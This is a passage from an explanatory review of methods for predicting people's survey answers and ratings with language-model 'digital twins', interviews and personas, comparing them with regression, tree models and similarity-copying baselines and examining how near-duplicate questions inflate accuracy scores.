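1. Ask the twins the new question, along with other questions that real people have already answered.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the twins' answers to the new question from their answers to the others.
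3. Apply the same weights to the real people's answers.

The twins supply only the relationships between questions. Their answers can be wrong about each individual, and even on average, as long as those relationships resemble the ones in human answers.

Fan and colleagues tested this on film ratings from 500 users, with twins run on GPT-4.1-mini. Twins that had read a user's ratings of 250 films predicted that user's ratings of other films with a correlation of 0.349. Adding the user's ratings of all the other test films to the prompt raised this to 0.406. Ridge regression with weights learned from the twins reached 0.516. It used the same human ratings and no human ratings of the target film. On 13 versions of the Twin-2K-500 twins, the best variant of the method improved the correlation by between 11% and 417%. The largest percentages presumably occurred where the original correlation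 was close to zero.

Some of the gain on films may come from detecting how generous each rater is. Generous raters give high marks to most films, and a regression on 249 real ratings detects this easily, while a twin may not. But the prompt with the extra ratings contained the same evidence of generosity, and the model used it less effectively. For film ratings, at least, part of the twins' weakness comes from how the model uses the record.

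## How much accuracy comes from similar questions

The twins did much better on policy questions than on most others, perhaps because their personas included closely related facts such as party and religion. An average over all the test questions does not show such differences.

Suppose a regression predicts people's answers to a held-out question from their answers to the most similar question available. If that question is a near-duplicate and the two correlate at 0.8, the regression explains 0.8² = 64% of the variance in the held-out answers. If it is on another topic and the correlation is only 0.2, the regression explains 0.2² = 4%. When half the test questions are of the first kind and half are of the second, the average is 34%, which overstates how well the regression infers answers across topics.

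| Test questions with a near-duplicate in view | Average variance explained, near-duplicates correlated at 0.8 | Same, correlated at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 4% |
| 10% | 10% | 7% |
| 25% | 19% | 12% |
| 50% | 34% | 20% |
| 75% | 49% | 28% |

A correlation of 0.8 is high for two single questions. In the General Social Survey, the highest correlation between the same-sex marriage question and any other question was 0.645. In Twin-2K-500, people's deviations correlated at only 0.612 with their own deviations a few weeks later. But even if near-duplicates correlate at only 0.6, having them for half the questions raises the average from 4% to 20%.

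Accuracy scores are inflated in the same way. If two yes/no questions each split people evenly and correlate at r, copying a person's answer from one to the other is right (1 + r)/2 of the time. Accuracy is then 90% for a correlation of 0.8 and 60% for 0.2, and a test with equal numbers of each would report an average of 75%. Researchers could avoid the problem by reporting separate results for questions with and without a closely correlated question among the inputs.

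### What wording can predict

Answers to some questions correlate because of what the questions mean. Anyone who agrees that today is Monday should also agree that tomorrow is Tuesday. Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014) argue in *Predicting Survey Responses* that many surveys contain weaker links of this kind. For example, someone who likes working at a company will probably also say that they don't want to quit. According to the paper's semantic theory of survey response, the meaning of the questions largely determines how the answers correlate, so a researcher can predict much of the pattern before anyone has answered.

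The researchers tested this with two text algorithms. One learned how words are used from newspapers, business magazines and press releases, and the other used WordNet, a lexical database. The algorithms rated how similar each pair of questions was in meaning, and the researchers compared these ratings with the correlations in four Norwegian samples.

| Survey | People | Variance explained by wording | By wording and scale membership |
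|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership, financial company | 1,649 | 79% | 86% |
| Leadership and motivation, research agency | 255 | 53% | 68% |
| Leadership and job attitudes, armed forces | 981 | 47% | 87% |
| Personality, business students | 5,332 | 0.4% | not reported |

The paper's abstract summarizes the results as 60–86% of the variance in "response patterns", although the 60% doesn't match any single result. This range refers to variance in the correlations between questions, although Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl describe it as variance in people's answers. The 45 questions in the leadership survey form 990 pairs, and similarity in meaning accounts for 79% of the variance in those 990 correlations. In *Culture Blind Leadership Research*, Arnulf and Larsen (2020) confirm that they claim to predict only how the questions relate to one another, not how high or low people's scores are.

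The two kinds of variance explained can differ greatly. In the armed forces survey, questions about leadership correlated with questions about outcomes, such as work effort, at about 0.16. An algorithm that predicted all of these correlations perfectly would explain 100% of the variance in the correlations, but people's answers to a leadership question would still explain less than 3% of the variance in their answers to an outcome question.

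The figures also overstate what the algorithms did by themselves. Both algorithms handle negation poorly and rate "It is raining" and "It is not raining" as very similar. For the leadership survey, the researchers therefore used leadership theory to decide which pairs should correlate negatively, and correctly identified 255 of the 264 that did. Most kinds of good leadership correlated with good outcomes at about 0.5, while passive leadership correlated with them at −0.19 or −0.36. Getting the signs right probably accounts for a large part of the 79%. The last column of the table depends even more on human answers. Adding scale membership lets the regression fit the average correlation for each pair of scales, so its predictions must match those averages exactly.

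Tests on new questions are stricter. *semanticfa* (2026), which presents software for analysing questionnaires from their text, describes a preregistered test of this kind by Hommel and Arslan. Their language model's predictions correlated at 0.59 with the actual correlations between single questions and at 0.84 with those between whole scales, which means they explained 35% and 71% of the variance.

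Even 35% is useful for a new question, because nobody has answered it yet and its correlations with other questions can't be measured. But a prediction also needs the question's average answer, which the semantic theory doesn't provide.

### Copying the most similar answer

If wording explains so much of how answers correlate, a language model might predict well just by repeating the person's answer to the most similar question. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl compared three models with a program that does roughly this.

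The researchers used two surveys. From a survey on self-driving cars, whose data are public, they took 22 questions and 500 respondents. From a survey on light electric vehicles, whose data have never been published, they took 21 questions and 426 respondents. For each person, they showed the models a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the answers and asked them to predict the rest. With 22 questions, the models saw 4, 11 or 18 answers.

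The program combines each question and possible answer into a sentence, such as "I agree that using a self-driving car would be enjoyable". It converts the sentences into numbers that represent their meaning and picks the answer whose sentence is closest to something the person has already said. The researchers tried two ways of producing those numbers, the older SBERT and a newer one from Google's Gemini.

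The next table shows which language models were significantly better than the best copying program.

| Known answers | Self-driving cars (public) | Light electric vehicles (unpublished) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna, Mistral 4 Small | none |
| 50% | all three | Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna |
| 80% | all three | Gemini 3.7 Flash |

The language models were mostly more accurate, but their advantage was smaller in the unpublished survey and disappeared when they were given only about four answers. With so few answers, the copying program with Gemini's numbers also produced data that matched the relationships between questions slightly better than the language models' data did.

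The scores are weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalizes large errors more than small ones. With half the answers known, Gemini scored 0.62, GPT 0.57 and Mistral 0.54 in a check on 100 people, while the copying programs scored 0.41 and 0.34 in the self-driving survey. The paper doesn't identify the survey the 100 people came from, so the gap between the language models and the copying programs is approximate.

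Part of the language models' lead over the copying program may reflect ordinary reading comprehension rather than insight into the person. One example prompt asks whether the person would trust self-driving cars and whether they would be suspicious of them. A language model infers from the wording that these questions call for opposite answers, but the copying program can predict "agree" for both.

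Another part may come from question averages. The researchers appear to have calculated kappa over all predicted answers together, so it has the same weakness as a pooled AUC. With squared penalties,

κ = 2 × covariance / (variance of answers + variance of predictions + squared difference between their means).

If differences between question averages make up 20% of the variance in answers, predicting each question's average for everyone gives κ = 2 × 0.2/(1 + 0.2) = 0.33. This is about as accurate as the SBERT program and uses no information about individuals. A language model can guess from general knowledge that most people would say they could read a car's manual, but the copying program cannot.

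The researchers also tried telling the models to maintain "a coherent personality, logic, and set of values," but this made practically no difference to their scores.

### Exposure to the survey during training

Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl suggest that the models did better on self-driving cars because their training data may have included the public survey or similar studies of this popular topic. They argue that when the models had few known answers and no such training data, they may have relied on the same general similarity that the copying program uses.

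The models probably didn't memorize individual respondents. If they had, they should have identified a person much better from 18 known answers than from 11, but their scores on the self-driving survey hardly rose between those two conditions. Exposure more likely taught them roughly how most people answer such questions. That knowledge would help however many answers a model sees, and it would raise kappa because of the way kappa was calculated.

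The two surveys also differ in how their questions are grouped, which has nothing to do with training data. The 22 questions about self-driving cars form six groups on themes such as trust and enjoyment. In the survey about light electric vehicles, eight of the 21 questions appear to belong to no group. If the groups are about equal in size, four random answers include at least one from the target question's own group about 45% of the time in the self-driving car survey and 25% in the other. The models may therefore have had less relevant evidence about light electric vehicles. But if so, the copying programs should also have done worse on that survey, and they did about equally well on both.

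A tie with the copying program also doesn't mean that the models were copying, since both may have scored poorly because four answers weren't enough. A more informative test would be to count how often the two methods made the same mistakes, as Suh and colleagues did for GEMS and a fine-tuned model. Researchers would need an unpublished survey about self-driving cars, or one published after the models were trained, to separate the effect of having seen a survey in training from the effect of its topic.

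The study has no statistical baseline, so we don't know whether the models beat methods that learn from other respondents. That probably depends on how much data is missing. The next table shows how much data from the self-driving survey these methods would have.

| Known answers per person | People with a known answer to a given question | People with known answers to both questions in a pair |
|---|---|---|
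| 4 of 22 | 91 | 13 |
| 11 of 22 | 250 | 119 |
| 18 of 22 | 409 | 331 |

With 4 known answers per person, 91 people answered each question, which is enough to estimate its average well, but only 13 answered each pair of questions, which is far too few to estimate a correlation reliably. Knowing what the questions mean should help most here. With 18 known answers, hundreds of people answered each pair, so a regression can estimate the correlations better and might well match or outperform the language models.

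### Adding similar earlier answers to a persona

In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia and colleagues measured how much a persona improves when it includes the person's answers to similar questions.

They used a Dutch panel that has surveyed the same people for years, and predicted answers from 2023 onwards using earlier ones. The panel repeats core surveys on topics such as health, work and politics, and also runs one-off surveys on particular subjects. They predicted core answers using personas built only from one-off surveys, and one-off answers using personas built only from core surveys. A persona therefore never included the person's earlier answer to the same core question, and near-duplicates of the question being predicted were probably much rarer than in a random split of one questionnaire.

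All personas included 34 background facts. Most also included a profile in which GPT-5.4 summarized the person's earlier answers. Two versions added the person's actual answers to related questions, chosen either for sharing words with the target questions or for being similar to them in meaning. The table shows how often predictions exactly matched the person's answer.

| Information in the prompt | Core, GPT-5.4 | Core, Gemini 3 Flash | One-off, GPT-5.4 | One-off, Gemini 3 Flash |
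|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 47.8% | not tested | 44.5% | not tested |
| Background facts | 50.7% | 51.5% | 44.6% | 45.8% |
| Facts and profile | 52.1% | 52.8% | 45.5% | 46.7% |
| Plus answers with shared words | 52.9% | 53.6% | 45.1% | 45.9% |
| Plus answers with similar meaning | 53.1% | 53.4% | 45.2% | 46.2% |

Similar earlier answers improved the core predictions by about one point and didn't improve the one-off predictions at all. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same pattern. Searching by meaning worked no better than matching words.

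This fits the idea that similar questions help a lot only when some of them are very close to the target. But the experiment may understate their value. The researchers retrieved one set of answers for each batch of up to 20 target questions, choosing those most similar to the whole batch. This could leave out an answer that closely matched one target in favor of answers loosely related to many. The profile also summarized the same history, so the retrieved answers may have added less new information.

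Everything the researchers told GPT-5.4 about a person raised its accuracy by only 5.3 points on core questions and by 1 point at most on one-off questions. The rest of its accuracy came from the model's general expectations about how people answer. Jia and colleagues didn't compare this accuracy with that of guessing the most common answer to each question, because finding that answer requires the same data that the personas are meant to replace. This makes sense for one-off surveys. For core surveys, however, the most common answers from earlier years and the person's own earlier answers were both available before 2023, so either would have been a realistic baseline.

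### Are correlated questions a leak or a sign of values?

When survey questions are correlated, a person's answers to some of them can partly reveal their answers to others. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, ask whether models' success reflects psychological reasoning or "sophisticated pattern matching on inputs with strong semantic overlap". *Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires* (2026) points out that questions with similar meanings may draw similar answers even if they don't measure the same underlying trait. One could argue that a fair test of understanding should therefore remove such questions.

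The opposing view is that we should expect correlations between opinions if people have values. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse made these correlations central to the study of belief systems, using the word "constraint" for how well one of a person's attitudes predicts the others. Schwartz's theory also predicts which values should go together. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) explains that the theory arranges values in a circle. Neighbours such as achievement and power are compatible and correlate positively, while opposites such as conformity and self-direction conflict. Someone who understood a person's values would use these relationships, so removing every correlated question would also remove the evidence of those values.

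Both sides are partly right, because a correlation can have several causes. Suppose the value people place on tradition correlates at 0.45 with their views on same-sex marriage, and also at 0.45 with their views on obedience in children. If nothing else connects the two topics, people's views on them correlate at 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.2. Suppose also that two near-duplicate questions about same-sex marriage correlate at 0.8. Tradition again accounts for about 0.2 of this correlation. The other 0.6 comes from causes specific to the topic or the wording, such as having a gay brother or reacting to the word "marriage".

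In this example, one distant question explains 4% of the variance, but a method could gain more from values by combining several such questions. Ten distant questions that each reflect tradition equally well, and are otherwise unrelated, explain 14%. Adding more questions could raise this to at most 20%, because that is all that tradition itself explains (0.45²). Even perfect knowledge of this value would therefore explain far less than the 64% that a near-duplicate explains. If a method scored about 60% on such questions, that would suggest it had used near-duplicates rather than inferred values unusually well.

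Separating wording from values is difficult partly because language reflects values. Pellert and colleagues used text-encoding models to measure how similar in meaning the 57 statements in one of Schwartz's questionnaires are, such as "It is important to him/her to have a good time". Like the 2014 algorithms, these models tend to miss negative relationships, so the researchers subtracted the average encoding from each statement's encoding. The resulting similarities, calculated without any respondent's answers, explained 55% of the variance in how similar Schwartz's 19 values are in human data. If similarity in wording captures about half the structure of values, correcting for it will also remove some of the models' information about values.

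Liu and colleagues tried to avoid overlapping questions from the start. They gave models 816 Chinese participants' answers to 20 personality questions and asked them to predict answers to nine other questionnaires, such as those on stress, resilience and attitudes to risk. They compared the correlations among the predicted scores with those among the real ones. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the real correlations explained 92% of the variance in the predicted ones. The models' predictions were also much better than those based on similar wording, and came close to those from statistical methods trained on the participants' answers.

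This is good evidence that language models have learned more about how traits go together than the overlap in wording reveals. However, the 92% is for correlations, as in the semantic theory, not for individual answers. Gemini also exaggerated the relationships by a factor of 1.42. Liu and colleagues think the models filter out the noise in human answers, but any prediction from so few answers tends to exaggerate, because it leaves out everything else that affects what people say. For linear regression, the factor is exactly 1/R, where R is the correlation between predicted and real scores, so an R of 0.7 would give a factor of 1.43 without any psychological insight.

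In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) looked inside 14 versions of Llama and Qwen models for knowledge of how traits relate. They identified patterns of internal activity for 16 traits, such as loneliness and empathic concern, and checked whether the similarities between the patterns matched the correlations between the traits among 272 Taiwanese students. The match was 0.66 in the largest model trained to follow instructions, and close to zero in small models and in those without such training. Adjusting for similar wording lowered it by less than 0.03 in every model, so the models contain some information about how traits relate beyond similar wording. Hsu and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that the models use these patterns to predict a person's answers.

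Both studies concern personality and well-being, so their findings may not apply to moral and political values. They also show that models have learned patterns across people in general. A model can capture the link between loneliness and low life satisfaction and still predict one lonely person's views poorly.

### Tests that could separate them

Kim and Lee removed the questions most correlated with one target question, and Wang and colleagues removed whole categories from a person's profile. A sharp drop in accuracy means the method depended on the removed questions, but these may have included the best evidence of the person's values as well as near-duplicates of the target. If accuracy stays high, the remaining questions contain enough information to predict the answer, but that information may be about the person's party or church rather than their values.

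A better test would remove questions with similar wording and keep those that are correlated but worded differently. Researchers should also give a regression the same reduced set of answers. If it matched the language model's accuracy, as GEMS matched that of the fine-tuned models, the test would show little about what the language model understands.

Even on new questions, a method can copy the answer to a similar question or recall published polls. The questions should therefore cover topics missing from the survey and date from after the model's training, and the comparison should include a copying program like the one in the vehicle study. A model that clearly beat this program on individual deviations would have to use some information about how opinions fit together. But it could make the same predictions from a correlation alone, such as churchgoers tending to oppose a certain policy,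 without representing the reasons for it.

Suppose most opponents of abortion in a country support the death penalty, but one of them has said that taking a life is never right. A method that relies on the usual correlation will predict that this person supports the death penalty, while one that uses the person's stated reason will predict opposition. A regression could also get this right if the data included enough people with the same combination of views, so rare combinations best distinguish the two approaches.

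*Surveys may assess language more than attitudes, study says* (2014), a university press release about the semantic theory, suggests that survey researchers also pay attention to such people because they reveal "actual and unexpected attitudes".

Jia and colleagues found that personas were least accurate for people with rare answer patterns. They defined rarity using the same answers that the personas had to predict, so any method that favours common answers would do badly on these people by construction. The finding therefore doesn't show that the models rely on what is typical. A fair test has to pick unusual people from their visible answers alone.

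Some strange combinations of answers come from people who misread a question or clicked the wrong box, and understanding their values wouldn't help predict these mistakes. Asking the same people again a few weeks later would show which unusual answers are stable enough to be worth predicting.

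## Predicting from interviews and other free text

Language models should have their clearest advantage when predicting from free text. In conversation, people give reasons that multiple-choice answers seldom include. For example, someone may mention that they oppose the death penalty because taking a life is never right. A language model can use that remark as written, but a regression can't use it until somebody turns it into numbers.

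### Two-hour interviews with 1,052 people

Park and colleagues tested prediction from interviews on 1,052 American adults in the summer of 2024. An AI interviewer spoke with each of them for about two hours, using a script from the American Voices Project, an earlier study. The script starts with "tell me the story of your life" and moves on to family, work, health, money, religion, race and politics. The interviewer also asked each person about 80 follow-up questions of its own. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. After the interview, they answered the core General Social Survey questions, and they answered them again two weeks later.

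A language model received each transcript and predicted that person's survey answers. The first version of the study used GPT-4o, and the current one uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers left out 27 survey questions that the interview also asked in nearly the same words, such as whether the person's mother had worked for pay. Including them would have raised Opus 5.5's accuracy by about three points. On the remaining 150 questions, they compared the interview with other descriptions of the same people:

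| Information in the prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 | Opus 5.5, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, race, party and ideology | 56.2% | 60.4% | 0.77 |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 56.2% | 59.7% | 0.76 |
| Answers to other survey questions | 64.9% | 69.3% | 0.88 |
| Interview | 65.6% | 69.4% | 0.88 |
| Interview and survey answers | 68.3% | 72.8% | 0.92 |

*Identity from the Outside* (2026), which proposes a research programme on AI copies of people, points out that the study's best-known figure, 85%, is normalized by dividing the agents' accuracy by people's own retest accuracy. People often misread it as the share of answers the agents got right. In the current version of the study, the interview agents score 0.83 with GPT-4o and 0.88 with Opus 5.5. The GPT-4o figure is probably below 0.85 because the researchers removed the overlapping questions.

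Giving everyone the most common answer scores 0.75 on this scale, so raw accuracy is easier to interpret. The Opus 5.5 interview agents are 69.4% accurate, halfway between giving everyone the most common answer (59.3%) and people's own consistency (79.5%). The demographic agents are only about one percentage point more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer.

### Boosted trees on the same people

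Park and colleagues also trained boosted decision trees, a method similar to XGBoost, for each of the 150 questions. The trees predicted a person's answer from their demographics, personality test and other survey answers, after training on about 840 other participants' answers to the same question. They scored 72.6%, 3.3 points higher than Opus 5.5 with the survey answers alone. Opus 5.5 matched them only when it also had the interview.

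The trees needed a lot of data to do this:

| People whose answers to the target question the trees learned from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 25 | 57.6% |
| 50 | 60.9% |
| 100 | 66.9% |
| 200 | 69.8% |
| 841 | 72.6% |

Opus 5.5 therefore predicts about as accurately from an interview with the target person as the tree-based models do from survey answers by that person and 200 others. Park and colleagues note that Peng and colleagues report a similar figure of about 200 people for twins built from survey data, although that figure is based on correlation rather than accuracy.

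The most accurate method was a language model fine-tuned on other participants' answers, with each person's interview and survey answers in the prompt. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the model, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-27B, from 69.0% to 75.2%. With only demographics in the prompt, the fine-tuned model scored 62.2%, practically the same as trees given the same demographics (62.1%).

The fine-tuned model beat the trees by 2.6 points, perhaps because the interviews contain information that the survey answers don't, or perhaps because the language model makes better use of the survey answers. Fine-tuning on the survey answers alone would help separate these explanations, but the researchers report no such test. Their baselines also don't include matrix factorization, nearest neighbours or MICE.

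### Turning an interview into numbers

The trees above never had access to the interviews. A fairer test of how well language models use text would give a statistical method the same transcripts in numerical form:

1. Split each transcript into chunks.
2. Convert each chunk into a list of numbers with a text-encoding model.
3. Average the lists for each person, and compress the result to a shorter list.
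4. Train a regression or another statistical model to predict survey answers from these numbers.

Park and colleagues used an OpenAI encoder to turn each person's transcript into 128 numbers, then trained the same kind of trees on them. The trees were 61.6% accurate, slightly below trees given five demographic facts and 7.8 points below Opus 5.5 given the same transcripts. Adding the 128 numbers to the survey answers didn't help either. The 7.8-point gap is the strongest evidence so far that language models predict better, because the trees had also learned from hundreds of people's answers to each target question.

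The 7.8 points may still overstate the advantage, because averaging the chunks hides most of what a person said. Suppose a transcript has 20 chunks, only one of which is about guns, and supporters and opponents of gun control differ by 1 on some number in that chunk's encoding. After averaging, they differ by 1/20, or 0.05. If the other 19 chunks vary independently between people with a standard deviation of 1, they move the average by about √19/20, or 0.22, more than four times the difference. Ridge regression might also have done better than trees, which split on one number at a time, because text encoders spread meaning over many numbers.

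A stronger baseline would encode the answer to each interview question separately. Another would have a language model fill in a table from each transcript, with columns such as churchgoing and trust in banks, and then train a regression on the table. This second baseline would show whether the language model's advantage lies in reading the interview or in predicting from it. The table might lose little useful information, since Opus 5.5 scored 68.7% when it received bullet-point summaries instead of the full transcripts. It scored 67.1% even with a random 80% of each interview removed.

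### Interviews reveal facts better than values

The results differ greatly between topics, which the average over 150 questions doesn't show. The next table shows Cohen's kappa for Opus 5.5, calculated for each question and then averaged. Calculated this way, kappa is 0 for any method that predicts the same answer for everyone, even if that answer is the most common one.

| Type of question | Demographics | Interview | Survey answers | Interview and survey | Same person, two weeks later |
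|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and behaviour | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Self-descriptions, such as happiness or class | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Political attitudes and voting | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Social and moral attitudes | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.62 |

Interviews are better than survey answers for predicting facts about a person, but worse for predicting attitudes, which are closer to values. To find out why, Park and colleagues had Opus 5.5 search 200 interview transcripts for the answer to each survey question. It found the answer stated or implied for 70% of the factual questions, but for only 24% of those on social and moral attitudes, including 1% where the answer was stated outright.

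For most attitudes, then, the model has to infer the answer, and it may use a correlation to do so. In one case, Opus 5.5 judged that a transcript implied a view on the death penalty because the person had called themselves "very liberal or progressive", an inference that relies on what liberals usually think. But where a transcript neither stated nor implied the answer, the interview agents were still five points more accurate than the demographic ones, so they also used weaker clues.

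The survey answers had an advantage on attitudes because some came from questions similar to the target question. When the model predicted someone's view of sex before marriage, for example, its input included their view of sex between teenagers.

Participants also played five games for real money, including one in which they decided how much of $5 to share with a stranger. Within each game, the interview agents' predictions correlated with people's choices at only 0.11 on average, compared with 0.04 for demographic agents. When people played again two weeks later, their choices correlated with their original ones at 0.44. The researchers suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values affect their behaviour.

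### Motivation to exercise

*Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used much shorter interviews, of 15 to 25 minutes, with 19 staff members of after-school programmes in the southeastern United States. The staff also rated 15 statements about why they exercise, such as "I exercise because it's fun", on a six-point scale. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicted the ratings from prompts with or without the interview and demographic facts.

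The models captured the overall pattern of ratings, but their answers varied less than people's did. How closely they matched the staff's answers depended more on the interview than on demographics, and the interview's relevance mattered more than its length. The models did worse on negatively worded statements and failed to reproduce how the statements group into different kinds of motivation.

With 19 people, a correlation across people has to exceed about 0.46 to be distinguishable from chance, so the study can't measure precisely how well the models tell individuals apart. It tested different chatbots, prompts and levels of randomness in the answers, but no other type of method. A regression on so few people would be unreliable, but each question's average rating would still be a good baseline. Predicting a person's rating from the average of the other 18 gives a typical error only about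 3% larger than predicting it from the true average.

### Written reviews and film ratings

Recommender systems usually learn from ratings alone, although many users also write reviews explaining their ratings. *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews* (Ryu and Yanaka, 2025) tested whether these reviews help language models predict ratings of films, books and recipes. Eight models received descriptions of five items and a user's rating of each, then predicted the user's rating of a sixth. In a second condition, they also received the user's reviews of the five items.

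Reviews improved the rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, and reduced the typical error in 21. OpenAI's o3 improved most clearly on films, where its correlation rose by 0.147 and its error fell by 13%. Reviews helped even when the five films were unlike the target, and o3 and GPT-4.1 did better with reviews of these films than with more similar films and no reviews.

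The researchers compared the language models with two baselines, matrix factorization and the average of the user's five ratings. On films, o3 with reviews had a smaller error than either baseline. On books and recipes, the language models had larger errors than the user's average, even with reviews. Most people in those datasets give nearly everything the top score, so a user's average is already a good prediction.

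Ryu and Yanaka consider the win over matrix factorization especially impressive because that method learned from all the users' ratings. But it had only five ratings per user, very few for placing someone on several scales, and it has no basis for predicting an item that nobody else has rated. Neither baseline used the reviews. The experiment shows that written reasons help a language model, but a recommender with more ratings, or with the reviews in numerical form, would be a stronger baseline.

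### Using a language model's guess as a predictor

Someone who wants the best prediction doesn't have to choose between the two kinds of method. Brand and Demirer, in *A Simple Approach to Using LLMs for Missing Data*, treat the language model's guess as one more input to a statistical model. For a survey question that some people have answered, this works as follows:

1. Predict the known answers with a standard method, fitted each time without the answers it is predicting.
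2. Ask a language model to guess the same answers from whatever text is available.
3. Regress the real answers on both sets of predictions. The coefficients are the weights.
4. Use these weights to combine the two predictions for each person whose answer is missing.

The regression also corrects the two faults found in digital twins. Its constant term removes an error in the average, and a small weight shrinks exaggerated differences between people.

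How much the guess helps depends on whether its errors differ from those of the standard method. If both are right on average, with typical errors s<sub>1</sub> for the standard method and s<sub>2</sub> for the language model, and the errors correlate at ρ, the best weight on the language model is

w = (s<sub>1</sub>² − ρs<sub>1</sub>s<sub>2</sub>) / (s<sub>1</sub>² + s<sub>2</sub>² − 2ρs<sub>1</sub>s<sub>2</sub>),

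and the standard method gets the rest. Suppose the typical errors are 10 and 12 points:

| Correlation between errors | Weight on language model | Typical error of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 7.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 9.3 |
| 0.83 | about 0 | 10.0 |

A guess that is worse than the standard method can therefore still improve the result, unless it mostly repeats the same mistakes.

Brand and Demirer tested the idea by predicting companies' revenue from their costs with linear regression. Adding a language model's guess improved the predictions, and larger models helped more. But the model also received each company's name and may have recalled its published revenue, which it couldn't do for a private person's opinions.

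*LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing* (Jiang and Liu, 2026) applied a similar method to survey answers. It trained a statistical model on 80% of the known answers, using numerical encodings of the question's text and the person's demographic profile, and then added guesses from eight language models. The table shows how often the prediction, rounded to the nearest option, matched the person's answer.

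| Method | Twin-2K-500 | OpinionQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's guess alone | 59.7% | 43.3% |
| Statistical model without guesses | 64.2% | 44.6% |
| With GPT-4o's guess | 65.8% | 43.4% |
| With the average of eight models' guesses | 67.5% | 44.4% |
| With all eight guesses as separate predictors | 68.4% | 46.4% |

On Twin-2K-500, adding the eight guesses to the statistical model raised its accuracy by 4.2 points, although GPT-4o's guess alone was less accurate than that model. Keeping the guesses separate worked better than averaging them, probably because the statistical model could learn which language models to rely on. On OpinionQA, adding a single guess didn't help, and adding all eight raised accuracy by only 1.8 points. On a third dataset, of answers to school mathematics questions, adding the eight guesses lowered accuracy from 87.6% to 85.5%.

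The statistical model was also fairly weak, because it didn't use the person's other answers as separate predictors. A model that did might gain less from the guesses. Park and colleagues' data would allow a harder test, which would add Opus 5.5's guesses from interviews as an extra predictor for the trees trained on survey answers. The guesses and the trees would use different evidence about the same people, so their errors should overlap less than if both used the survey.
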